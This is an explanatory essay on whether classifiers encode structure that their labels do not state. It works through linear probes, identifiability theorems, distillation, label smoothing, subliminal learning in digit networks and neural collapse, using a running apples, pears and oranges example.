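# Classifiers That Learn More Than Their Training Labels, and Whether What They Encode Counts as Discovery

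## What a classifier is trained to do, and the argument that it learns more

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as scans with and without a tumour. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Each example used to train them has a training label, the category someone assigned to it, and training rewards the network only for producing the right label. Yet researchers who examine the numbers inside a trained classifier often find information beyond the categories, including groups within a category, quantities that vary smoothly, and attributes that the labels don't cover. Some of these researchers hope to learn new facts about the world this way. Whether they can depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

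Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, imagine a classifier that separates photographs of apples from photographs of oranges. Oranges are all much the same colour, but apples may be red, green or yellow, and the label "apple" does not record which. Most of what follows uses this example, with pears added as a third category so that it is large enough to show how a classifier works.

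The network has two parts. The encoder takes the pixel values of a photograph $x$ and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. The list at a given layer is that layer's representation of the photograph. A final layer then turns the last representation into one number for each category. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, divide their models in the same way, and the encoders of their face classifiers end in a layer of 64 numbers. Suppose that the fruit network has the same size, and write $h = E(x)$ for its last representation. For each category $c$ the final layer holds 64 weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and computes a class score, or logit:

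$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If a network gives a photograph of a green apple scores of 5 for apple, 2 for pear and −1 for orange, the softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and the network outputs "apple".

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the category on the training label. For the green apple the loss is about 0.05. If someone had labelled the same photograph "orange", it would be about 6.05. After each batch of photographs, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight in the network, including the encoder's, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This raises the apple score for this photograph and lowers the pear and orange scores, and the calculation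 has no term for colour.

A researcher who wants to know whether colour is nevertheless present in the network can use a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher runs photographs of apples of known colour through the trained network, records the representation $h_k$ at layer $k$, and fits a very small classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, to predict red or green from $h_k$ alone. The network's own weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. They trained the probes to predict the network's original categories, but pointed out that probes can test for any other factor. If the colour probe succeeds on new photographs, colour is part of the network's encoded structure, meaning the regularities that people can recover from a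 classifier's representations or scores although its training labels do not state them.

The structure a network encodes contains no information about the fruit that was not already in the pixels, because each layer computes its numbers from the layer before and can only keep or lose information. Alain and Bengio express this with the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is the information that two variables share. But a network does change how easily a simple reader can extract the information. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the image file in raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

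### The argument in five premises

People who hope to learn something new from a classifier rely on an argument with five premises, which they seldom write out in full.

1. To label new inputs correctly, a network must compute intermediate features of them.
2. Some of these features carry structure that the training labels do not state.
3. Training does not erase that structure.
4. People can read it out.
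5. What they read out is true of the world and was unknown before, so it is a discovery.

The argument for premise 1 is that a new photograph of an apple differs from every training photograph in almost every pixel. The classifier therefore has to compute something between the pixels and the answer, perhaps edges, then roundness, then a stalk. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists a version of this among the working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks. On that view, the numbers inside a network encode the state of intermediate variables, or "features", which successive layers combine. The premise would fail for a task so easy that a single weighted sum of the pixels was enough to determine the category.

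Premise 2 is that useful features need not match the categories. Red skin is evidence against a pear, whereas green skin doesn't settle the question and makes shape more important. A network that computes colour can therefore achieve a lower loss, even though colour is not one of the labels. Premise 2 would be false if every feature were only a rougher version of the categories, so that anyone who knew the label could predict all the features.

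There is also a mathematical case for it. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that under certain assumptions a classifier has to recover the hidden factors behind its data. They suppose that each photograph comes from a point $u$ on a sphere, whose coordinates stand for things like colour and position, and that no two points produce the same photograph. Each category has a central direction $v_c$, and its examples scatter around that direction with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa v_c \cdot u}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly they cluster. If all categories are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of category $c$ as

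$$p(c \mid u) = \frac{e^{\kappa v_c \cdot u}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa v_j \cdot u}}$$

This has the same form as a softmax. A classifier with the lowest possible loss must reproduce these probabilities, so (leaving out the constants $b_c$) the difference between any two of its scores must satisfy

$$(w_c - w_{c'}) \cdot h = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'}) \cdot u$$

When the representation has as many numbers as there are hidden coordinates, and the categories are numerous and point in enough different directions, these equations force $h$ to be a linear transformation of $u$. A linear probe could then read colour from $h$ even though no label named it. Theorists call this kind of guarantee, that training must recover the true factors up to some simple transformation, identifiability. Its practical value depends on whether its assumptions hold. Three kinds of fruit supply only two independent equations,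 far too few to fix 64 coordinates, and no real training run is certain to reach the lowest possible loss.

Premise 3 needs its own support, because once the network can tell an apple from a pear, training on the labels does not reward keeping the colour. The arithmetic of the final layer provides part of that support. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, and three categories have two independent differences, so the loss responds to $h$ along at most two directions. It does not directly affect the other 62, where traces of colour or background can remain, though other parts of training, such as a penalty on large weights, may still shrink them. The premise would fail at the last layer if training drove all the apples to a single point there. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes a tendency towards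 this. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) states the limiting case, in which the variance of last-layer representations within a category vanishes as training proceeds. Red and green apples would then have the same $h$, and no probe at that layer could separate them.

Premise 4 concerns reading structure out of the classifier, which depends on the structure's form as well as its presence. A linear probe finds colour if the representation shifts in a consistent direction as apples go from green to red. It may miss colour that the classifier encodes nonlinearly, and it can test only for properties that someone has thought to name. Premise 4 would fail if only another large network, trained on many labelled examples, could read colour out, since that network might have learned to recognise colour from those examples. A successful probe shows that colour can be decoded, but not whether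 the classifier uses it to reach its answer.

Researchers disagree sharply about premise 5, which moves from the network to the world. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, write that deep networks contain rich representations of physical phenomena, and that these may yield new principles if researchers extract them properly. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, reply in effect that interpretability research interprets the model, not the world. They object mainly to relying on the models, rather than to the tools, because they think a model can predict very well without learning the mechanism that produces the data. If they are right, premise 2 is already in doubt, at least for anyone looking for mechanisms.

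*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) takes a more matter-of-fact line. Suppose that a program which searches for formulas to fit data returned a gravitational potential of

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

in which the second term is a surprise. Physicists would judge it by the same reasoning as any other new claim, whatever its origin. By that standard premise 5 fails if the pattern is an artefact of how someone gathered the data (all the green apples photographed on one kitchen counter, say) or if fruit growers had known it for years, and the word "discovery" may carry further conditions besides.

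### Three kinds of encoded structure

Encoded structure takes different forms, and evidence for one form is weak evidence for another. The most accessible form is graded information in the class scores, which anyone who can see all the scores can use without examining the network's internals. The green apple above had a pear probability about 20 times its orange probability. A red apple with scores of 5 for apple, 0 for pear and 1 for orange would also be classified as an apple, but its orange probability would be about 2.7 times its pear probability. The training label treats pear and orange as equally wrong in both cases, so the ordering came from somewhere else. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, call such probabilities a side effect of learning. Their example is a picture of a BMW, to which a good classifier gives a very small probability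 of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot.

Subclasses are distinct groups of examples within one label. Red apples and green apples, for example, might form two separate clouds of points in the space of representations, with few apples in between. Someone would have to compare many photographs to see this split. Kage and Andreadis give a medical case where such a split would matter more. Two patients may both be labeled "responded to the drug" but have responded for different reasons, and a classifier may process them differently even though it gives the same answer for both.

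More surprisingly, a network may encode attributes unrelated to any label. Suppose two people took the fruit photographs with different phones, and each photographed equal numbers of apples, pears and oranges. Knowing the fruit then doesn't help you guess the phone. If a probe can still identify the phone from $h$, the network has kept information that neither subdivides a category nor correlates with one. Song and Shmatikov use the term overlearning for cases in which the extra attribute is sensitive. Their main example is a network trained to classify faces by gender, whose representations also let an observer infer race and even identity. They were concerned with privacy, but the finding also matters to people looking for new knowledge, because a property not covered by any label may also be one that nobody has thought to record.

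The boundaries between these forms are not strict. Apple colour can create subclasses and also tilt the scores towards pear or orange.

### Neighbouring claims

The claim that classifiers encode more than their labels resembles three other findings about neural networks. Because those findings are well supported, people tend to cite them as if they settled whether the claim is true.

A network can be more accurate than the labels that trained it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, and it still classified over 90 per cent of digits correctly. They explain that the random labels roughly cancel out, leaving a small signal in favour of the correct category. A fruit network could similarly learn to recognise apples from a badly labelled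 collection. This would be useful and impressive, but the network would only be correcting mistakes about categories people already had, and the correction would contain nothing about red and green.

A network can also memorise its training labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard networks can fit labels assigned at random, though they do no better than chance on new images. Such a network contains information that no description of the categories would supply, namely which photograph received which arbitrary label, but this is a record of its training set. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. They found that the networks agreed on the training images but disagreed, with growing confidence, on images they had not trained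 on. Networks trained on true labels agree on both. How a memorising network classifies a new image of an apple therefore depends on its starting weights, which makes it a poor source of facts about apples. However, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a probe for the inner layers of networks trained on shuffled labels that predicts the true labels more accurately than the networks' own output does, so a network that memorises may also encode structure.

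Transfer, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, is the finding most often mistaken for encoded structure. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) describe how the first layers of image networks learn to detect edges and blobs of colour that suit many tasks, while the last layers become specific to one. An engineer might take the fruit network, replace its final layer and retrain the whole network on a few hundred apples labelled by variety. This retraining, called fine-tuning, changes the encoder. If the new network separates Granny Smith from Gala, part of what it encodes about colour may come from the variety labels, so its success cannot show how much the encoder held before fine-tuning. Song and Shmatikov describe two ways to exploit overlearning. In the first, an observer infers an attribute from the representations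 of a finished model. In the second, someone attaches a new classifier to one of the model's layers and fine-tunes the result. Only the second involves retraining of this kind. A probe for apple colour also learns from new labels, but training it adjusts only the probe's own few weights and leaves the encoder unchanged.

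## What the class scores reveal beyond the winning class

A classifier computes a score for every class each time it labels an input, so reading those scores doesn't require a probe. Most users look only at which score is highest. Hinton and colleagues trained a second network on all the scores, and how well that network learned measures what the lower scores contain.

### Training one network on another's scores

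Their first tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A good classifier is nearly certain about almost every digit, so its probabilities for the wrong digits are tiny, but they differ from image to image. For one handwritten 2, it might give a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7, while for another 2 those probabilities might be reversed. The scores therefore show which 2 looks more like a 3 and which looks more like a 7, even though both images have the same training label, "2".

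In distillation, as Hinton and colleagues call their method, a teacher network supplies its probabilities as "soft targets" and a student network trains to reproduce them. Probabilities as small as $10^{-6}$ hardly affect the cross-entropy loss, so a student could get them badly wrong at almost no cost. The method therefore divides every score by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_c(T) = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

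The green apple has scores of 5 for apple, 2 for pear and −1 for orange. At $T = 1$ its probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, and at $T = 5$ they are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The order is the same, but at the higher temperature the student must get pear and orange roughly right to reach a low loss. The student trains at this temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ afterwards. When $T$ is very large compared with the scores, the method amounts to copying the scores by least squares, after subtracting each image's average score.

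The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels in any direction. It made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network, with 800 units per layer, made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The student's training images included no shifted digits, so some of what the teacher had learned from them must have passed to the student through the teacher's scores.

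Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, so it already recognised about 87 per cent of the threes without having trained on any. Most of the errors occurred because the constant $b_3$ in the final layer was much too low, since no training image had 3 as its main answer. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, with 14 on threes, so the student now got 98.6 per cent of them right. They chose 3.5 because it gave the best result on the test set, which makes the corrected figure slightly optimistic, though a single number cannot contain much information about the shape of a 3. In a harder version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3 per cent of the test digits, and 13.2 per cent after a similar correction.

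The student learned about the digit 3 from a teacher that had trained on labelled 3s, rather than working it out for itself. It had an output for 3 from the start, and the teacher's soft targets for every other digit included a probability of being a 3. These probabilities conveyed how closely each image resembled a category that people had already named, so finding an unnamed category requires different evidence.

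Scores can also show how named categories relate to each other. Hinton and colleagues took a network trained on JFT, an internal Google dataset of 100 million images with 15,000 labels, and ran a clustering algorithm on the covariances of its predictions to find categories that it tended to predict together. The clustering did not require the true labels. One cluster contained bridges, cable-stayed bridges, suspension bridges, viaducts and chimneys, and another contained tea parties, Easter, bridal showers and baby showers. The training labels did not encode any of these relationships. Such clusters need careful interpretation, because the first one does not show whether chimneys were grouped with bridges for their shape or for the settings in which people photograph them.

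Not every score is informative. The training loss barely responds to a wrong category's score once it is far below the winner's, and Hinton and colleagues warn that such scores may be very noisy. When they shrank the student to 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which suggests that a small student learns better when it ignores the lowest scores. A training set of 60,000 digits also cannot confirm a probability of one in a billion. The ratios between small probabilities express resemblance as the network computes it, and they may not match how often a 2 of that shape turns out to be a 7.

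### How label smoothing removes the similarities

Whether the scores hold this information depends on how the teacher learned. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied a common training technique that softens the labels themselves. Ordinary training sets a target $y_c$ of 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing replaces it with

$$y_c^{LS} = y_c(1-\alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

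where $K$ is the number of categories and $\alpha$ is often 0.1. For a photograph of an apple, the three fruit targets become 0.933 for apple and 0.033 each for pear and orange. To reach the lowest loss, a network must now give pear and orange equal probabilities, and the apple score must exceed both of the others by $\ln 28$, or about 3.3, whether the apple is red or green. Ordinary labels impose no such rule, so pear and orange are free to differ from one apple to the next.

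Müller and colleagues noticed the consequence when they tried to repeat an earlier distillation result on MNIST. They trained one teacher with dropout, which randomly switches off units, and the other with label smoothing.

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Label smoothing | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The more accurate teacher produced the worse student. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Students of ordinary teachers all did better than students trained with label smoothing and no teacher. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than that baseline, and sometimes worse.

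Plots of the last representation show why. With ordinary labels, each category forms a broad cluster, and categories such as poodles and tench (a kind of fish) grade continuously into each other, so one could in principle measure how tench-like a particular poodle is. Label smoothing draws each category into a tight cluster at equal distances from the others, much as in neural collapse, and the gradation almost disappears. Müller and colleagues also estimated this loss of information directly. Using 600 training images, half of airplanes and half of dogs, they estimated how much the difference between the two class scores revealed about which image the network was processing. The estimate rose quickly early in training and then slowly fell towards $\ln 2$, especially with smoothing. At that value, the score difference would reveal only whether the image showed an airplane or a dog, which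 is already in the label.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) partly defends smoothing. It reproduces the tight clusters but argues that smoothing also pushes similar categories further apart, which gives the student more distinguishable features to learn from. Smoothing may therefore still be useful for preparing teachers, but this is little help to someone looking for structure in the scores, because a wider gap between poodles and other dogs doesn't restore the differences among poodles. Before interpreting a classifier's scores, a researcher has to find out whether its makers used label smoothing, since its accuracy won't show this.

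### When scores determine a hidden position

Distillation shows that scores contain useful similarities but leaves open how precise they are. The theorem of Reizinger and colleagues gives an exact answer for its idealised case, in which inputs come from hidden points $u$ scattered around category directions $v_c$ with concentration $\kappa$. In terms of probabilities, its equation for the difference between two scores is

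$$\ln p(c \mid u) - \ln p(c' \mid u) = \kappa\,(v_c - v_{c'}) \cdot u$$

Everything on the left comes from the classifier's output, so each pair of categories gives the position of $u$ along one direction. Enough pairs determine $u$ completely.

Besides the conditions already described, which include training to the lowest possible loss, the process that turns $u$ into an input must be continuous. If $u$ has $d$ coordinates, the directions $v_c$ must also not all lie in one flat surface of fewer than $d$ dimensions, which requires at least $d+1$ categories.

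The proof that a representation $h$ of $d$ numbers is then a linear function of $u$ takes only a few lines. Choose $d$ pairs of categories whose differences $v_c - v_{c'}$ point in independent directions, and write the equations for all of them together as

$$A h = \kappa B u$$

where the rows of $A$ are differences between the final layer's weights and the rows of $B$ are differences between category directions. $B$ is invertible because its rows are independent. $A$ must be invertible too. If some combination of its rows cancelled out, the same combination of the rows of $B$ would give zero for every point on the sphere, which independent rows cannot do. Hence $h = \kappa A^{-1} B u$. The left-hand side, $Ah$, consists entirely of score differences, so someone who knew $\kappa$ and the category directions could calculate $u$ from the scores without examining the layers inside. Real researchers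 do not know the directions, which is why the theorem promises $u$ only up to an unknown linear transformation. They would need some examples with known values to work out what that transformation is.

Suppose that the hidden point is an angle on a circle, that apples centre on 0°, pears on 120° and oranges on 240°, and that $\kappa = 2$. A particular apple lies at 40°. Its scores are

$$2\cos 40° = 1.532, \qquad 2\cos 80° = 0.347, \qquad 2\cos 200° = -1.879$$

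and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.747, 0.228 and 0.025. The winning category by itself reveals only that the angle lies somewhere between −60° and 60°. To do better, write $u = (x, y)$ and use the two log-ratios:

$$\ln\frac{0.747}{0.228} \approx 1.19 = 3x - \sqrt{3}\,y, \qquad \ln\frac{0.747}{0.025} \approx 3.40 = 3x + \sqrt{3}\,y$$

Adding the equations gives $x \approx 0.76$, subtracting them gives $y \approx 0.64$, and the angle whose tangent is $0.64/0.76$ is 40°, to within rounding. An apple at −40° would have the same apple probability, but its pear and orange probabilities would be swapped. Rounding the orange probability to 0.02 or 0.03 changes the angle by less than 1.5°.

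With only two categories, at 0° and 180°, the scores don't fully determine the hidden angle $\theta$. The difference between them is $4\cos\theta$, so 40° and −40° both give probabilities of 0.955 and 0.045, however precisely these are measured. Any two points on a circle lie on one line, and the difference between the two categories' scores doesn't depend on position at right angles to that line.

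### How far the theorem reaches in practice

Reizinger and colleagues first trained classifiers on artificial data that met their assumptions. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true hidden coordinates that a linear function of the representation can predict.

| Hidden dimensions | Categories | Concentration $\kappa$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
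| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

With 100 categories, recovery is almost perfect in five dimensions but noticeably worse in twenty, even though 100 is still well above the number the theorem requires. Recovery was very poor in further runs with ten categories and ten or twenty dimensions, which had fewer categories than the theorem requires. The shape of the scatter also matters. $R^2$ was still 99.6 per cent when a normal distribution replaced the assumed one, but it fell to 85.4 per cent with a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values.

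The fall at $\kappa = 50$ matters most for real classifiers. At high concentration, the categories hardly overlap, and the overlap is the theorem's only source of information. If $\kappa$ were 50 in the fruit example, the apple at 40° would have a probability of about 1 in 7 trillion of being a pear. The equations would still hold, but a network could reach almost the lowest possible loss using only coarse features, and random variation between training batches would hide the remaining signal. Reizinger and colleagues offer this explanation, and they found that larger batches improved recovery.

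The guarantee fails when labels are completely certain. Suppose that every fruit between −60° and 60° is an apple. The true probabilities are then 1 and 0, and their log-ratio is infinite. The network can keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making its scores larger, and any encoder that puts each fruit on the correct side of the boundary allows this. The network need not give fruits at 10° and 40° different scores. Many labels for clear photographs are nearly this certain, as are those for handwritten digits, which a good network misclassifies less than 1% of the time. Yet soft targets worked on digits. Since the theorem barely applies to such cases, the similarities those targets carried must depend a good deal on how networks generalise.

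The theorem also has the category come first and the hidden factors follow from it. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, argue that human labelling more naturally runs the other way, with somebody noticing shape and colour and then picking a label. They prove that a network can then recover each factor separately, instead of a linear mixture of them, if there are as many labelling tasks as factors, the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and training forces the numbers in the representation to be independent. Earlier theorems that separated the factors could require twice as many categories as factors. But Ahuja and colleagues still make each label partly random, with a probability that varies smoothly with the factors. In both models the log-odds of the labels are linear in the hidden factors.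 This uncertainty in the labels makes it possible to recover the factors, and the direction of causation seems to matter less.

Whether a network has reached a global minimum is hard to check, but it can be partly tested, because at the minimum the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Müller and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy and found an average gap of 15 percentage points for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of photographs, and 7 points for one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Dividing all the scores by a single well-chosen number reduced both gaps to about 2 points. This kind of error matters fairly little for the theorem, because it multiplies every score difference by the same factor and $h$ remains a linear function of $u$. However, the test covers only the confidence in the winning category, and recovering $u$ depends on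 the small probabilities of the other categories.

Reizinger and colleagues used DisLib, a benchmark of image sets with recorded properties such as size and position. They trained networks to predict only the object's category, then fitted linear decoders to their representations. In one set, the correlation between true and decoded object size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a decoder that used the raw pixels. For horizontal position in photographs of real objects, it was 0.83, compared with 0.14. In dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the network's 0.99 for position is less impressive because pixels alone gave 0.92.

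These results are good evidence that classifiers encode more than their labels, but weak evidence for the theorem. dSprites has three shapes, and each appears at every position, so a perfect shape classifier's scores would contain no information about position. Three categories give only two equations in any case. Position stayed in the representation for some reason other than the theorem, perhaps the design of the layers. The DisLib comparison also lacks an untrained network, which would show how much of the improvement over pixels came from training.

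Their last test, which did include untrained networks, used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs in which annotators marked ways an image departs from what is typical, such as being darker or having an unusual shape or texture. Linear decoders applied to two standard ImageNet classifiers predicted most of these factors well above chance, though some, including brightness, could also be decoded from untrained networks or from the pixels. Reizinger and colleagues accept that the annotators' categories are probably not the true hidden factors of photographs, so the test supports linear readability in general but cannot show that a classifier has recovered the variables that generated its data. Recovering those variables is a stricter requirement, and it matters to physicists, who have turned the scores of some classifiers into physical quantities.

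### Scores that describe the network itself

A classifier's outputs can contain information about the classifier as well as the input. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this with digits in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Kitkana and Arora repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026).

Kitkana and Arora use a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that correspond to no class. The teacher trains on labelled digits with a loss that uses only the ten class scores, so its three extra outputs change only because the layers beneath them change. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, and trains on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three extra outputs. It receives no digits, labels or class scores. When tested on real digits after training,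 the student's ten class scores gave the right answer 55 per cent of the time on average, against 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain how this can happen. Training on digits moves the teacher's weights away from the shared starting point. Matching the teacher's extra outputs pulls the student's weights partly in the same direction, and since the class scores depend on the same inner layers, they move as well. If teacher and student each take a single training step, the student's class scores for a digit change by an amount proportional to

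$$M M^{\top} g$$

Here $g$ is the change in scores that would lower the teacher's loss fastest. The matrix $M$ measures how much the class scores on the digit and the extra outputs on the noise depend on the same weights. A small step never moves the student's scores against the correct answer, because $g \cdot M M^{\top} g = |M^{\top} g|^2$ cannot be negative. One $M$ in the product comes from the student and the other from the teacher, and they match only because the two networks started with the same weights. If the starting weights differ, the guarantee no longer holds, and Li and colleagues report that shared starting weights are a strict prerequisite in their experiments.

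Over the many steps of real training, the effect is faint but persistent. Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which the student's weights were moving with the direction that would most improve its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they agreed slightly on 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure when only the constants in the network could change.

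Random noise contains no digits, so the teacher's outputs on it instead carry a trace of how its weights moved during training, which a student can use only if it started from the same weights. To learn from the similarities in ordinary soft targets, however, a student does not need to share the teacher's starting weights. In the experiment with the missing 3, the teacher had 1,200 units per layer and the student had 800, so they could not have started from the same weights, and the student still learned to recognise 3s. Testing whether an independently built network can learn the same thing from the scores is therefore a useful check on what they contain.

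This test is not sufficient, because memorised labels can pass it. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) scattered points on a plane, assigned each to one of three categories at random, and trained a teacher until it had memorised every label. They then trained students on 60 per cent of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the category labels got about 30 per cent right, roughly what guessing would achieve. Those trained on the teacher's soft targets got about 50 per cent right, although there was no pattern in the data.

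This leak does not depend on starting weights. In Behrens and Zdeborová's simplest case, the teacher computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so each score it gives is one linear equation in its weights. They obtained the student directly by solving these equations. With enough equations, the solution is the teacher's own weights, so the student also reproduces every label the teacher memorised. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem about hidden points, except that here the scores reveal the teacher's weights instead of a property of the input.

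They found something similar in a task that does have a pattern, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. A teacher that had memorised 3,830 sums without learning the rule could pass on memorised answers that its student had never trained on. At a temperature of 10, a student trained on enough of these sums got all the remaining ones right but did no better than the teacher on new sums. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft targets are almost the same as ordinary labels, a student with enough examples could learn the rule its teacher had missed. Raising the temperature exposes more of what a teacher has computed, including accidents of its training. To tell these accidents from real structure, a researcher has to train a second classifier on different examples and from different starting weights, then check whether its scores show the same pattern.

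## Subclasses hidden inside a single label

Premise 3 is that training does not erase structure missing from the labels. The most serious objection to it is neural collapse, in which images with the same label end up with almost the same last-layer representation. Papyan, Han and Donoho documented this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, and kept training them well after they labelled nearly every training image correctly.

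### What collapses

Papyan and colleagues describe four properties of neural collapse, and the first two concern the representations. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the last representation of the $i$-th training image in category $c$, $\mu_c$ for the average over that category, and $\mu_G$ for the average over all categories. Two matrices describe the spread within categories and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^{\top}$$

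The first property is that $\Sigma_W$ shrinks towards zero. Because a network can make all its distances smaller just by rescaling, researchers compare the two spreads:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

$C$ is the number of categories, $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$, the pseudo-inverse, inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions where the category averages differ. Suppose the averages for the three fruits lie 10 units from their common centre, spaced at 120°, and photographs of each fruit lie about 1 unit from their average, spread evenly in all directions within the plane of the three averages. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is then $\tfrac{2}{3} \times (1/10)^2$, or about 0.007.

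The second property is that the category averages become equally distant from $\mu_G$ and as far apart from each other as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. The angle is 120° for three categories and about 96° for ten. The final layer's weights line up with these averages, so a fully collapsed network would give a training photograph of a BMW equal probabilities of being a garbage truck and a carrot. Complete collapse would therefore also remove the similarities that Hinton and colleagues found in the class scores.

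$\mathrm{NC}_1$ can be low even when examples within a class still differ, because it measures spread only in the directions that separate the class averages. Three averages lie in a plane, so in a representation of 64 numbers the pseudo-inverse ignores any spread in the other 62 directions. Red and green apples could differ along one of those directions even if $\mathrm{NC}_1$ were zero. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that, in a model of species photographs, variation within a species remains in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. However, that model differs from a typical classifier because it learns to match photographs with the text of taxonomic names. It also covers far more species than the 768 numbers in its representation, whereas theories of collapse usually assume fewer categories than numbers.

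### Why the simple theory leaves out the images

Most theoretical explanations of collapse use the unconstrained feature model, which removes the encoder and lets training choose the last representation of each image freely. With the final layer held fixed, the best representation for an image labelled $y$ minimises

$$-\ln p_y(h) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,|h|^2$$

where the second term is a penalty on large numbers. This function is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, and the image does not appear in it. Every apple therefore gets the same $h$, whatever its colour, and only the labels matter.

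In one version of the model, even the arrangement of the categories depends on how the labels are coded. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses training with squared error on balanced categories, with each label coded as a 1 for its own category and 0 for the rest. As the penalty on the final layer's constants increases, the category averages move from the equally spaced arrangement to one in which they are all perpendicular, like the codes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states the objection strongly, saying that each class ends up on a single vector and "all other information of the class is suppressed".

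A real encoder has less freedom, since it must compute every representation from pixels with the same weights. It can't move one apple's representation without moving those of other apples that look like it. Theorists have begun to include the data in their analyses. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises an analysis by Hong and Ling in which whether a shallow network collapses depends on its design and on the data's signal-to-noise ratio.

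Measured collapse also varies widely. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in the original experiments was around $10^{-4}$ for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet, so photographs in the same ImageNet category remained well spread out. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice, even though collapse gives the lowest possible loss when categories are balanced.

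Images outside the training set may keep more of their variation. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found no collapse on CIFAR-10 test images in a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Other researchers have reported that collapse extends to new images. The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between the spread of training images and that of all possible images is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the category.

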